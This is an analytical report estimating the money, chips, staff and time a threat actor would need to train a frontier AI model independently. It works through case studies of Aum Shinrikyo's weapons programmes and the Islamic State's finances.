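# Which Threat Actors Could Train a Frontier AI Model Themselves

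## What an independent frontier training run requires

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, called weights. In training, computers produce the weights by working through an enormous body of text, predicting what comes next, and adjusting the numbers slightly after each prediction so that later ones improve. Anyone who has a model's weights can alter the model and run it on their own machines, with nobody monitoring its use.

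Some developers publish a trained model's weights for anyone to download, making it an open-weight model. Others, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and sell access, which lets them refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. The choice matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, because they are the most likely to help someone do a kind of harm that older tools did not make easy.

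Withholding a model's weights protects people only if dangerous actors cannot get an equally capable model some other way. Critics of withholding argue that any state, sect or gang with enough money will soon train its own, because knowledge of how to train models leaks out and computing gets cheaper every year. If they are right, a company that withholds its weights gives up the benefits of openness for little added safety.

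People often pair this argument for futility with another, that other developers will publish something comparable. Considerable evidence supports it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a nonprofit institute that collects data on AI, put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones on a general index of capability. The gap is wider in cyber skills, where Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. A model's lag is the number of months it trails the closed frontier, and a model with a short lag is near-frontier.

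But these figures measure what well-funded companies can train and choose to give away, which is no evidence that a sect or a crime ring could train the same model. If Z.ai and its peers stopped publishing, everyone else would have to rely on independent replication, which means training a comparable model from scratch without the original's weights. Two cheaper methods resemble it. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on selected data at a small fraction of the original cost, but it requires that model's weights. Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so it requires access to the stronger model.

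The candidates for independent replication are threat actors, meaning groups, states, firms or people able or willing to do serious harm. The term describes capacity and is not an accusation. Some of the governments and companies with enough money to do it have threatened nobody.

The requirements also depend on the actor's goal. An actor may want to match the frontier, which advances quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Another actor may want only a fixed dangerous capability, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen. The price of a fixed capability falls over time, so this actor can wait and pay less, even if better models exist. Much of the disagreement about whether independent training is futile comes from people having different goals in mind.

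### The bill for one model

Developers train a model in two stages. Pre-training, a long pass over text, gives the model its general knowledge. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, first through fine-tuning on chosen examples and then through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. The final training run is all the computation from both stages that goes into the released model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

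The best itemised breakdown of training costs is a few years old. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the costs of 41 models from before 2024, each among the ten largest of its day. On average, AI chips took 44% of the hardware and energy cost of a final run, the rest of the servers 29%, the network that joins the servers 17%, and energy 9%. Networking is expensive because the chips constantly exchange partial results and a slow link leaves thousands of them idle, which is also why gaming computers scattered across thousands of homes can't serve as a training cluster.

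Cottier and colleagues then added the cost of staff and experiments for OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. Staff, including their share awards, accounted for 29–49% of the total cost, computing hardware for 47–64% and energy for 2–6%.

The total cost depends heavily on whether the developer buys or rents the hardware. Chips remain usable after a run, so the study counted only the value they lost during it, at about 28% a year. By that method, GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost $40 million, while buying the same hardware outright cost $800 million. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high as the first method's on average, still far below the purchase price.

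The gap between the low and high figures matters more for threat actors than for companies. A company can rent a cluster, or buy one and reuse it, so it pays something near the low figure. An actor that no cloud provider will rent to has to pay the high figure up front, and may have little use for the cluster afterward.

By the method that gives the lower estimates, training costs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest publicly announced run would cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027.

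### Where the frontier stands now

That projection has held up rather well. The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at roughly 5e26 FLOP (a 5 followed by 26 zeros). At ordinary rental prices, such a run costs a little under $1 billion. Newer models probably used more compute. *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, roughly estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model codenamed Spud each used around 1e27 FLOP. Runs above 1e26 FLOP are no longer rare. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to pass that level, in February 2025, and on current trends about 30 models will have done so by the start of 2027.

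The leading laboratories spend far more each year than any single training run costs. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, found that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

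The long-term contracts are larger still, and they are growing quickly. In late October, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported that figure from the company's share prospectus. A week later, *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that a new filing had raised expected spending to more than $895 billion, most of it on infrastructure, with around $448 billion to be spent before the end of 2030.

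A threat actor would not need all of a frontier laboratory's compute, because much of it goes to inference, the running of finished models for customers. OpenAI, which serves around a billion people, divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research. A group that wanted a model only for its own use could skip nearly all of the inference half, but it would have to pay for everything itself, without income from customers to help fund the next model. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, against $5.6 billion of compute costs.

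The machines sit in data centres, which engineers now size by electrical power. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, with servers making up 60% of the total cost of ownership. Spread over the life of the equipment, that comes to about $8.5 billion a year in Epoch AI's cost model. The annual cost depends heavily on how long the servers last, rising to about $13 billion if they last three years and falling to $7 billion if they last seven. On the model's assumptions, electricity costs only about $600 million a year.

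The largest site Epoch AI lists is at New Carlisle, where Amazon houses computing for Anthropic. It cost about $35 billion and has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity. Its computing power equals that of about 700,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip the industry uses as its standard for comparison.

Power is a small part of a project's cost, but the project can still fail if enough power can't be generated and delivered to one site. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 gigawatts of AI data centres would take about a quarter of generating capacity in Japan, half in France and 90% in the United Kingdom. None of those countries would struggle to power a single one-gigawatt site, though, so generating capacity limits a national AI industry more than it limits one training run.

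### Final runs and everything before them

A follower might hope to save money on experiments. R&D compute is all the computing a company spends on developing models, including final training runs, small-scale trials, synthetic data generation, and models that fail or are never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of final runs with total R&D compute spending for OpenAI and two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both Chinese companies had to disclose their R&D compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of their final runs from the models they had released, assuming a one-quarter delay between spending and release. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

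| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share on final runs | Final runs, approx. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

If nine-tenths of the leader's money goes on finding out what works, a follower who already knows this could in theory spend only the remaining tenth. Denain and Wu list several cheap ways to find out. Ideas spread through publications and rumour. A competitor can train on a frontier model's outputs, or study its behaviour and infer how its developer built it. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps.

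The two followers in the table did not get nearly that large a discount. MiniMax spent more than four times the cost of its final runs on R&D compute, and Z.ai spent about eight times, close to OpenAI's ten. MiniMax looks a bit more like a company that skips experiments, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. But final runs make up a higher share of its R&D compute largely because of one family of video models, Hailuo. Without Hailuo the share falls to around 12%, although that figure is too low because the total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. Denain and Wu call their evidence on catch-up inconclusive, and it is hard to say more with three companies and wide error bars.

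Followers still run many experiments, probably partly because published recipes leave things out and a recipe tuned for one cluster and dataset does not transfer cleanly to another. Mistakes also waste more in a larger run, so a team with less money has more reason to test first. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, describes experiments as the way to be sure of the algorithms before betting on a long and expensive run.

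The absolute size of the budgets does favour the futility argument. MiniMax and Z.ai each developed a full range of models on less than a twentieth of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. GLM-5.3 came later and presumably cost more, but many governments and some criminals could afford tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, which is far less than tens of billions.

### Working out the price of a run

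Denain and Wu convert FLOP into dollars with a formula that anyone can apply to a rumoured model:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3600) × price per GPU-hour

Chip speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the run achieves, which is less than 1 because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Multiplying by 3600 converts operations per second into operations per hour. A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, and is the usual unit for pricing training.

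The H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, has a peak of 9.89e14 FLOP per second. At 30% utilisation it delivers about 2.97e14 FLOP per second, or 1.07e18 per hour. A training run the size of Grok 4's, 5e26 FLOP, would take about 468 million GPU-hours and cost about $940 million at $2 per GPU-hour. At the same rate, a run of 3e24 FLOP would take about 2.8 million GPU-hours and cost $5.6 million.

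The 30% utilisation and $2 price are both assumptions. Denain and Wu allow utilisation of 15–35% in pre-training and prices of $1.50 to $3.00, so the highest cost is nearly five times the lowest. The table applies those ranges. It also shows how many chips the run would occupy if it had to finish in 90 days, and the R&D compute it would imply at the shares found for MiniMax (the low end) and OpenAI (the high end).

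| | 5e26 FLOP | 3e24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 468 million | 2.8 million |
| Cost at 30% and $2 | $940 million | $5.6 million |
| Cheapest to dearest | $0.6–2.8 billion | $3.6–17 million |
| Chips for 90 days | 217,000 | 1,300 |
| Implied R&D compute | $4.1–9.8 billion | $25–59 million |

The bottom row is a rough estimate because the shares cover all of a company's research for a year, not just the preparation for one model. For single models, Cottier and colleagues assumed that total development took only 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run. A disciplined project with one goal might come closer to that range.

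The H800 figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, but chips run considerably faster on 8-bit numbers, which some developers now use. The LessWrong estimate is 1.3e27 FLOP in three months, based on 8-bit arithmetic on 200,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. That is about 430 million GPU-hours, so by this estimate a run more than twice the size of Grok 4 would cost slightly less than the $940 million above.

### What the headline figure leaves out

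The $5.6 million figure widely quoted in early 2025 for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek covers the rent on the chips for one successful run, though many readers took it for the cost of building a near-frontier model. It excludes salaries and the experiments, which on the evidence above multiply the sum several times over. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, staff cost Z.ai $72 million in the first half of 2025 and MiniMax $48 million in the first nine months, and both count as small firms.

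Data can also cost a lot, and Cottier and colleagues left it out of even their fuller cost estimates. Reinforcement learning is another expense, and it uses chips much less efficiently than pre-training because the model has to generate attempts before they can be scored. At 5% utilisation instead of 30%, the same number of FLOP costs six times as much.

The rental price also assumes that a provider will rent chips to the actor. If the actor had to build its own cluster at New Carlisle's ratio of about $50,000 of capital per H100-equivalent, the 217,000-chip cluster in the table would cost close to $11 billion, compared with $940 million in rent. The 1,300-chip cluster would cost about $65 million, compared with $5.6 million in rent.

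A large training run can also produce a disappointing model. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 after a very large pre-training effort, and Josh You told Transformer he believed the company found it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Unlike OpenAI, a group that had spent everything on one attempt could not absorb such a result.

### Four tests for any actor

To train its own frontier model, an actor needs money, chips, people, and the ability to run a large project for a year or more without being stopped. All four requirements are much higher for matching the frontier than for training a modest model with a fixed dangerous skill.

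Meeting the high bar costs several billion dollars for a model of Grok 4's size, including experiments, and that figure rises every year. Meeting the low bar costs somewhere in the tens of millions, or more if the actor has to buy its chips.

Money alone does not secure chips, because a seller can refuse a buyer who has the cash. Governments can also block sales through export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips, or of the tools to make them, to certain countries. Cloud companies can close a customer's account, and a few companies hold most of the world's AI compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71% of it at the end of 2025. Even OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. According to Forlini, Anthropic's prospectus warns that its main suppliers compete with it and could put their own needs first. The risk of losing access should be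 much greater for an unfriendly government or a front company.

The number of chips needed for a frontier run is also hard to hide. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 give OpenAI the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory about 1 million, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 615,000. A 90-day run at 5e26 FLOP would have occupied about a third of SpaceXAI's fleet. The chips also need to be close together, since training across several distant sites is less efficient. By contrast, a run of 3e24 FLOP needs about as many chips as a mid-sized company might rent without attracting attention.

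The number of people needed is harder to estimate. The lists of contributors on published papers grew from 25 names for GPT-3 to 284 for GPT-4 and 941 for Gemini, but they overstate the size of the teams. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a typical GPT-4 contributor gave about a fifth of their working time, which makes 284 names equal to fewer than 60 full-time staff. They put the median contribution of 428 of the people listed for Gemini at around 1%. The lists also leave out the people who run the data centres. A model at the frontier in 2023 seems to have needed a core of several dozen very good engineers, with a few hundred others to call on. Cottier and colleagues put the median cost of one such person at $330,000 a year.

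Money alone does not buy the necessary skill. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer, when discussing xAI's attempt to win by sheer spending, "Algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy." AI may be reducing the skill required. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use had recently been doubling about every month. It is not yet clear how far such tools let a small team do the work of a large one, but they could make the team sizes of 2020–2023 an outdated guide.

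The remaining requirement is time. Frontier training runs have been lengthening by a factor of about 1.4 a year, but Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than roughly nine months don't make sense. Chips and methods keep improving, so a developer who waits can start with better ones. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length T that has to finish on a fixed date starts T earlier, with tools that are worse by a factor of e^(−gT). Its useful output is therefore proportional to T × e^(−gT), which peaks at T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, or about fourfold together, which makes g about 1.4 and T about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

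Up to that point, a longer run needs less capital. Spread over 8.6 months, the 5e26 run needs about 75,000 chips instead of 217,000, and buying them would cost under $4 billion instead of $11 billion. But a developer has to build the cluster, prepare the data and run experiments before the final run, so even a quick project takes a year or more from the first order of chips.

During that time it needs a steady supply of power, spare parts and staff at a site that the police, a rival army or a foreign intelligence service could find. At about 1.5 kilowatts per H100, the ratio in the LessWrong estimate, 217,000 chips draw about 325 megawatts. Epoch AI, a nonprofit, tracks sites of that size using satellite images and building permits. The 1,300 chips of the smaller run draw about two megawatts and would fit in an ordinary commercial building.

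## Aum Shinrikyo: a wealthy sect with its own scientists

On 20 March 1995, five members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and sending about 6,000 to hospital. By then the sect had spent five years, on and off, trying to make chemical and biological weapons, with its own factory, laboratories and university-trained scientists. No other known terrorist group has run such an ambitious technical programme, so Aum shows roughly the most that such a group can achieve.

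The fullest account is *オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security. Between 2008 and 2012, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his team interviewed former leaders of the sect, some of whom were under sentence of death. Prison rules limited the interviews to an hour and banned recording, and the head of the biological programme refused to talk. In this second edition, the team withdrew its earlier conclusion that the sect's factory had produced small amounts of sarin.

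### Money, members and scientists

In 1984 Chizuo Matsumoto, an acupuncturist who later took the name Shoko Asahara, opened the Tokyo yoga studio that grew into Aum. He taught that the world was heading for catastrophe and urged followers to leave their families and hand over everything they owned. Danzig and colleagues count about 1,300 members in mid-1987 and 4,000 at the end of 1989. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* gives about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff inquiry by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, put worldwide membership at 40,000 to 60,000, most of it in Russia. Few members were involved with weapons. According to Bleek, roughly a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks, and followers who staffed the production sites often did not know what they were helping to make.

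Estimates of the sect's wealth differ by a factor of fifty. The Senate staff cited Japanese government estimates of more than ¥100 billion, then about $1 billion. The Moscow Times' *Judge Rules To Deny Sect Status* cited a Japanese newspaper's valuation of ¥2 billion, or $20 million, for 30 properties and companies. The lower figure leaves out cash, and police found ¥700 million and ten kilograms of gold in a single building. The higher figure also looks doubtful, because the court-appointed liquidator could pay victims only ¥1.5 billion, 40% of what the sect owed them, according to the Japan Times' *Aum's bankruptcy proceedings to end 13 years on* (2008). Aum may have hidden or spent a lot before then, but ¥100 billion in seizable assets would have covered those debts many times over.

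According to Japanese press reports cited by the Senate staff, the sect paid foreign companies over $400 million in three years, about $300 million of it to a Taiwanese firm for computers and parts. Aum ran a chain of computer shops, so most of that money probably bought stock for resale and reflects turnover rather than wealth. Still, Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor, told Danzig's team that the sect had as much money as it needed in the early 1990s.

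Aum also had members with good degrees. Its "science ministry" (Aum copied the structure of the Japanese government) reportedly had over 300 members, though only some were skilled scientists. Hideo Murai, who ran it, had studied physics and worked in research at Kobe Steel. Masami Tsuchiya, the main chemist, had a master's degree and reportedly joined because the sect's laboratories were better than his university's. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, was a qualified vet who abandoned a medical doctorate in 1988 to join, according to the judgment that condemned him to death (Courts of Japan, 2002). Fumihiro Joyu, a leader who became Aum's spokesman, had a master's degree in artificial intelligence according to the Senate staff's account, or in telecommunications according to Danzig's.

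### What the sect built

Endo's programme began in spring 1990, shortly after Asahara and his followers ran for parliament, spent about $7 million and won no seats. Members built fermentation tanks, brewed hundreds of tonnes of liquid and sprayed it from trucks around Tokyo some 20 to 40 times. Nobody fell ill, including a member who fell into a tank and nearly drowned. The programme stopped that autumn and resumed in 1992 with a different bacterium, which the sect released repeatedly in 1993. Later genetic analysis identified it as a harmless strain that vets use to vaccinate livestock. Endo had apparently convinced the other leaders that he could turn it into a deadly one.

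The chemical programme got further. Tsuchiya made a few grams of sarin in his laboratory in mid-1993, and Murai then ordered the production of 70 tonnes. The sect set up two front companies to buy equipment and materials, and declared its factory complete that September. About 100 members worked there, and the United Nations later estimated that the building and its contents had cost $30 million. The factory leaked, had a serious accident and closed in December 1994 without producing sarin.

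Aum made all the sarin it used in the laboratory, in batches of up to about 30 kilograms, less than a two-thousandth of its production target. Sarin from one batch killed eight people in Matsumoto in June 1994. The sect destroyed its stock after a newspaper reported on 1 January 1995 that there were traces of sarin production near the factory. Two months later, it learned that police were about to raid its buildings and rushed to make the weak mixture it used in the subway attack.

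### Why it failed, and whether a training run would fail the same way

Danzig and colleagues conclude that Aum had plenty of money but was short of skill, and most of the causes they identify stem from that shortage.

The most basic problem was a lack of hands-on knowledge. When the study first came out, Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quoted Danzig: "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." Chemistry was easier because a trained person could follow published work, as Tsuchiya did. But the same approach failed at the factory, where Nakagawa thought the managers had enlarged a laboratory process without adapting it. Only one of the factory's planners had worked in a chemical plant, for a year, and it was a different kind of plant. Joyu tried and failed to hire an experienced Russian engineer.

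Training a model has the same two parts. The first is knowing the basic methods, which are in public papers, and a good graduate could train a small model from them. The second is keeping tens of thousands of chips working on one calculation for months, which engineers learn by doing, mostly inside a few companies. A group that succeeded on a small scale and then went straight to a huge cluster would repeat Aum's mistake.

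The sect also promoted people for devotion. Endo kept his programme through repeated failures because he ranked high in the religious order and had raised a lot of money. Tsuchiya, a far better scientist, ranked below him. When Tsuchiya objected in 1994 to a production method that two colleagues favoured, Murai scolded him and the sect kept the worse method. Another member warned Murai that a truck the sect was converting for an attack would catch fire. Murai overruled him, and the truck caught fire. These failures came from how the sect was run, so they would affect a training run just as much as a chemical programme. A leader who orders 70 tonnes of sarin from someone who has made a few grams would probably also order the biggest model he could pay for and skip the experiments.

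Aum's leaders kept the work secret among trusted followers, so they could not advertise for the specialists they lacked or ask outsiders what was going wrong. They also preferred making equipment to buying it, partly for fear of leaving a trail. When Asahara learned that a European sprayer would take two months to arrive, he had members build one, which broke repeatedly. A sect that made its own equipment would fail to train a frontier AI model, because no sect can make advanced chips.

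But training a model needs much less secrecy than making nerve agent, which seems to me the largest difference between the two kinds of project. Training is legal, and thousands of people do it for a living. A group with an innocent-looking company could hire engineers and sign contracts with suppliers openly, and hide only its purpose. That would have been hard for Aum, which the press was attacking by late 1989, but a less notorious group might manage it.

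## The Islamic State and other well-funded armed groups

The Islamic State, a jihadist group also known as ISIS or ISIL, was for a few years the richest terrorist organisation in the world. It seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014 and declared a caliphate there. At its largest, that autumn, it held 41,000 square miles and ruled eight million people, according to the Wilson Center's *ISIS After the Caliphate* (2018). It could tax and rob whole cities, whereas Aum Shinrikyo had lived on its followers' savings and its businesses.

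### Income at the peak

Estimates of the Islamic State's income vary widely. *Caliphate in Decline* (2017), by the International Centre for the Study of Radicalisation (ICSR) at King's College London and the accounting firm Ernst & Young, drew partly on leaked documents. It put revenue at up to $1.9 billion in 2014 and at most $870 million in 2016. Nearly all of this revenue depended on holding territory, and it came from taxes and fees; oil; and looting, confiscations and fines. ICSR found no hard evidence that foreign donations still mattered, and thought that antiquities and ransoms had probably never brought in much.

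Looting, confiscations and fines made up 52% of the Islamic State's revenue in 2014, or about $1 billion at the top of the range, but only 20% in 2015, according to NDTV's account of the study. Fighters could rob the banks in the towns they captured only once, so the group then had to rely on taxes and oil. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, cites a US Treasury estimate for 2015 and lower estimates for 2016 that rest partly on press reports. *The IS Economy*, an article from the period, gives a monthly figure for mid-2015, shown in the table as a yearly rate.

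| Source | Period | Revenue, yearly rate | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICSR | 2014 | up to $1.9 billion | 52% looting, confiscations and fines |
| US Treasury, cited by the Combating Terrorism Center | 2015 | about $1 billion | half taxes, half oil |
| *The IS Economy* | mid-2015 | about $960 million | 50% taxes and confiscation, 43% oil |
| ICSR | 2016 | at most $870 million | taxes, oil and looting |
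| Combating Terrorism Center | July 2016 | about $440 million | no breakdown |

Both figures for 2015 are roughly $1 billion, or about $120 for each person under the group's rule. The oil share is also plausible. International Business Times reported that UN experts thought the group could produce nearly 47,000 barrels a day and sell them for $18 to $35 each. That comes to between $310 million and $600 million a year.

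### What the same income would buy today

Models of today's kind did not exist in 2015, so this comparison uses today's prices. Renting the chips for a final training run the size of Grok 4's costs about $940 million, nearly all of the group's 2015 revenue. Experiments and failed attempts would bring the computing bill to between $4 billion and $10 billion. No cloud company would knowingly rent to the Islamic State, so it would probably have to buy its own cluster for around $11 billion, almost six times its revenue in its best year.

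A modest model with one dangerous skill is much cheaper. Renting the computing power costs tens of millions of dollars, and buying the chips for the final run costs about $65 million. The Wilson Center put the Islamic State's income at $81 million a month in spring 2015, so on paper the group could have paid for such a project with a month or two of income.

Little of that income was spare, though. "It needs to fix roads. It needs to pay teachers," Peter Neumann, ICSR's director, said in a report carried by WSVN, a Miami television station. Al-Qaida, he noted by contrast, never had to run health services. The Islamic State also had to pay an army. The Wilson Center counts more than 40,000 foreign fighters who joined it and over 25,000 more from inside Syria and Iraq. *The IS Economy* adds that the group probably saved some revenue for future operations and for affiliates abroad, such as the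 one in the Philippines.

The US-led coalition also attacked the Islamic State's income. In October 2015 it began Operation Tidal Wave II, a bombing campaign that King's College London credits with destroying much of the oil infrastructure and transport the group relied on. KPBS's *New Report Finds ISIS Territorial Defeats Are Also Hitting The Group's Wallet* (2017) shows a US air strike on a cash distribution centre near Mosul. By November 2016 the group had lost 62% of its peak territory in Iraq and 30% in Syria, and a year later it had lost 98% of its peak territory across both countries.

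A frontier training project takes at least a year from the first order of chips. The caliphate collapsed about three years after its peak, and hostile aircraft were overhead for most of that time. A data centre drawing 325 megawatts would have been among the easiest targets in the country. The group could have hidden the two-megawatt site that a modest model needs, but it would still have had to get the chips there.

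The Islamic State earned money from local taxes, often paid in cash, and from crude oil that it sold cheaply, and this income was hard to spend abroad. A handful of companies supply advanced chips in quantity, and any of them would commit a serious crime by knowingly selling to a group under UN sanctions. A middleman might smuggle in a few dozen chips, but buying more than a thousand, with the servers and network to connect them, would take a company with a bank account and a believable reason for the order.

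### The money that is left

When the caliphate fell, the Islamic State no longer had to pay for governing, and it still had savings. UN Secretary-General António Guterres put them at up to $300 million, according to the South China Morning Post's *Down, not out Islamic State has US$300 million war chest*. They shrank quickly, with the UN's estimates falling from $100–300 million to $10–25 million, according to Insight Monitor's *The state of terrorist financing, as seen by the United Nations*. The US Treasury's *Fact Sheet* (2022) estimates the group's cash in Iraq and Syria at no more than $25 million. By 2024 the Treasury's estimate was $10 million, and it had no substantial update when the Treasury OIG's *Lead IG OCO Memorandum Q1 FY2026* (2026) was published.

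That sum would cover the $5.6 million rent for one successful training run of a modest model, but not the earlier experiments or a second attempt.

The Islamic State struggles even to pay its fighters and their families. The US Treasury's *Fact Sheet on Countering ISIS Financing* (2023) reports that the core organisation could not keep up payments to the families of dead and imprisoned members, probably its largest expense. The UN Security Council's sanctions monitors (2025) reported that it had cut fighters' pay to $50–70 a month, the lowest ever, and often paid late. The UN Security Council's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026) puts the number of its fighters in Iraq and Syria at about 3,000. At those rates, their pay totals around $2 million a year.

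More of the money now moves through branches in Africa and Asia, but none of them is rich by AI standards. In 2024 UN monitors told the Security Council that the Somali branch was the organisation's top earner. By early 2026 a military campaign had reduced that branch to 200–300 fighters and cut off its income from three ports. The Afghan branch, Islamic State Khorasan, had about $10 million in savings in 2025, some of it in Middle Eastern property. The monitors said money did not limit that branch's operations, which fits Neumann's remark that none of the attacks in Paris, Brussels and Berlin was expensive. According to Chu Hai College's *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team*, which summarises the findings up to June 2026, the whole organisation was at a low point after losing several leaders, including its deputy leader that May.

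Other armed groups have more money. Al-Shabaab, al-Qaida's affiliate in Somalia, is funded mainly by extortion and forced taxes. The usual estimate of its revenue is $100 million a year, and one government told the UN monitors that it could exceed $200 million. JNIM, the al-Qaida affiliate in the Sahel, reportedly received about $50 million in 2025 for a single hostage, a member of a Gulf royal family.

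Al-Shabaab could therefore pay for a modest training project out of one year's income, probably with money left over. But it could hardly run one in Somalia. In autumn 2025 its senior leaders left the town of Jilib to avoid attack, and at about the same time it moved its radio station to another town.

Unlike these groups, Hezbollah in Lebanon and the Houthis in Yemen have ties to a state. Hezbollah has long relied on money from Iran. The Houthis govern much of northern Yemen, where they collect taxes and customs duties, and Iran supplies them with weapons. Iran could provide the money to train a model but not the chips, because the United States bars their sale to Iran too. If Iran did obtain a large cluster, it would have good reason to train the model itself and give an ally only the finished model.

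### Adapting what is already on sale

The Islamic State was technically capable in some ways. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, describe how it used drones, without help from any state, to drop explosives, observe targets for artillery and car bombs, and film propaganda. Its engineers also improved car bombs by trial and error, and tried packing scooters, bulldozers and captured armoured vehicles with explosives.

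The quality of the Islamic State's car bombs declined during the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had died. They had learned by practice, and their replacements had not had time to do the same. A project to train a frontier AI model would similarly depend on a few dozen people, with much rarer skills.

The group had its best results in media. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, rates the group's use of social media at the height of its power above that of most governments. Younger members who had grown up with the technology did much of this work. The group only had to make good use of platforms that belonged to others.

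Researchers explain this pattern fairly consistently. Audrey Kurth Cronin, whose theory Broekaert and Clarke summarise, argues that violent extremists take up technologies that are cheap, easy to get, simple to use, and easy to carry and hide. Most are on sale to the public. CSIS adds that terrorist groups are cautious about new technology because failure does them so much harm. A new kind of bomb that fails to explode wastes money and embarrasses the group, and testing it gives the police more chances to notice. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade.

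Religious doctrine is less of an obstacle than one might expect. Jihadists forbid many things they associate with other worldviews, but they mostly treat technology as neutral, whoever makes it. Supporters usually try new tools first, and official magazines approve them later.

A frontier training run is a poor match for every item on Cronin's list. It is very expensive, it ties the group to one site for months, and the group can't buy one ready-made. CSIS expects terrorist organisations to rely overwhelmingly on commercial and open-source tools rather than frontier systems of their own.

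There are exceptions to the pattern. Aum Shinrikyo built a nerve agent factory when guns would have been cheaper. UN monitors report that al-Qaida's branch in Yemen wants to manufacture its own drones, with dedicated staff, after years of using commercial models. That would still be a small step, since the branch already knows drones and can copy Houthi designs.

### How armed groups use AI now

Islamic State supporters began experimenting with generative AI around 2023. That August, a pro-Islamic State technology outlet published advice on using ChatGPT safely. After the group's attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, a supporter circulated a video bulletin with an AI-generated newsreader, and others argued about whether religious law allowed it. Later videos blurred the newsreader's face, apparently to respect a ban on depicting living beings.

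In June 2025 Islamic State Khorasan's magazine told readers that using AI was a personal religious duty, then withdrew the claim. Its practical suggestions were mild and included using a chatbot to plan a modest-fashion business. Broekaert and Clarke, who studied the articles, found that they reflected a shallow understanding of the technology.

Supporters' private conversations were more worrying. On a chat server that the Islamic State runs, some discussed using chatbots for explosives, cyberattacks and code for drones, though Broekaert and Clarke could not tell whether anyone had succeeded. *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense, cites a study that found the Nigerian group Boko Haram using AI to plan attacks and troubleshoot weapons. UN monitors judged in February 2026 that armed groups had become more proficient with AI, mainly in propaganda, without a step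 change in capability. All these examples involve models that someone else trained.

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet, tracks cases in which AI assisted a real plot or attack. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The count does not establish that the attackers would have failed without AI. It also lags behind events, since many cases become public only through arrests and trials.

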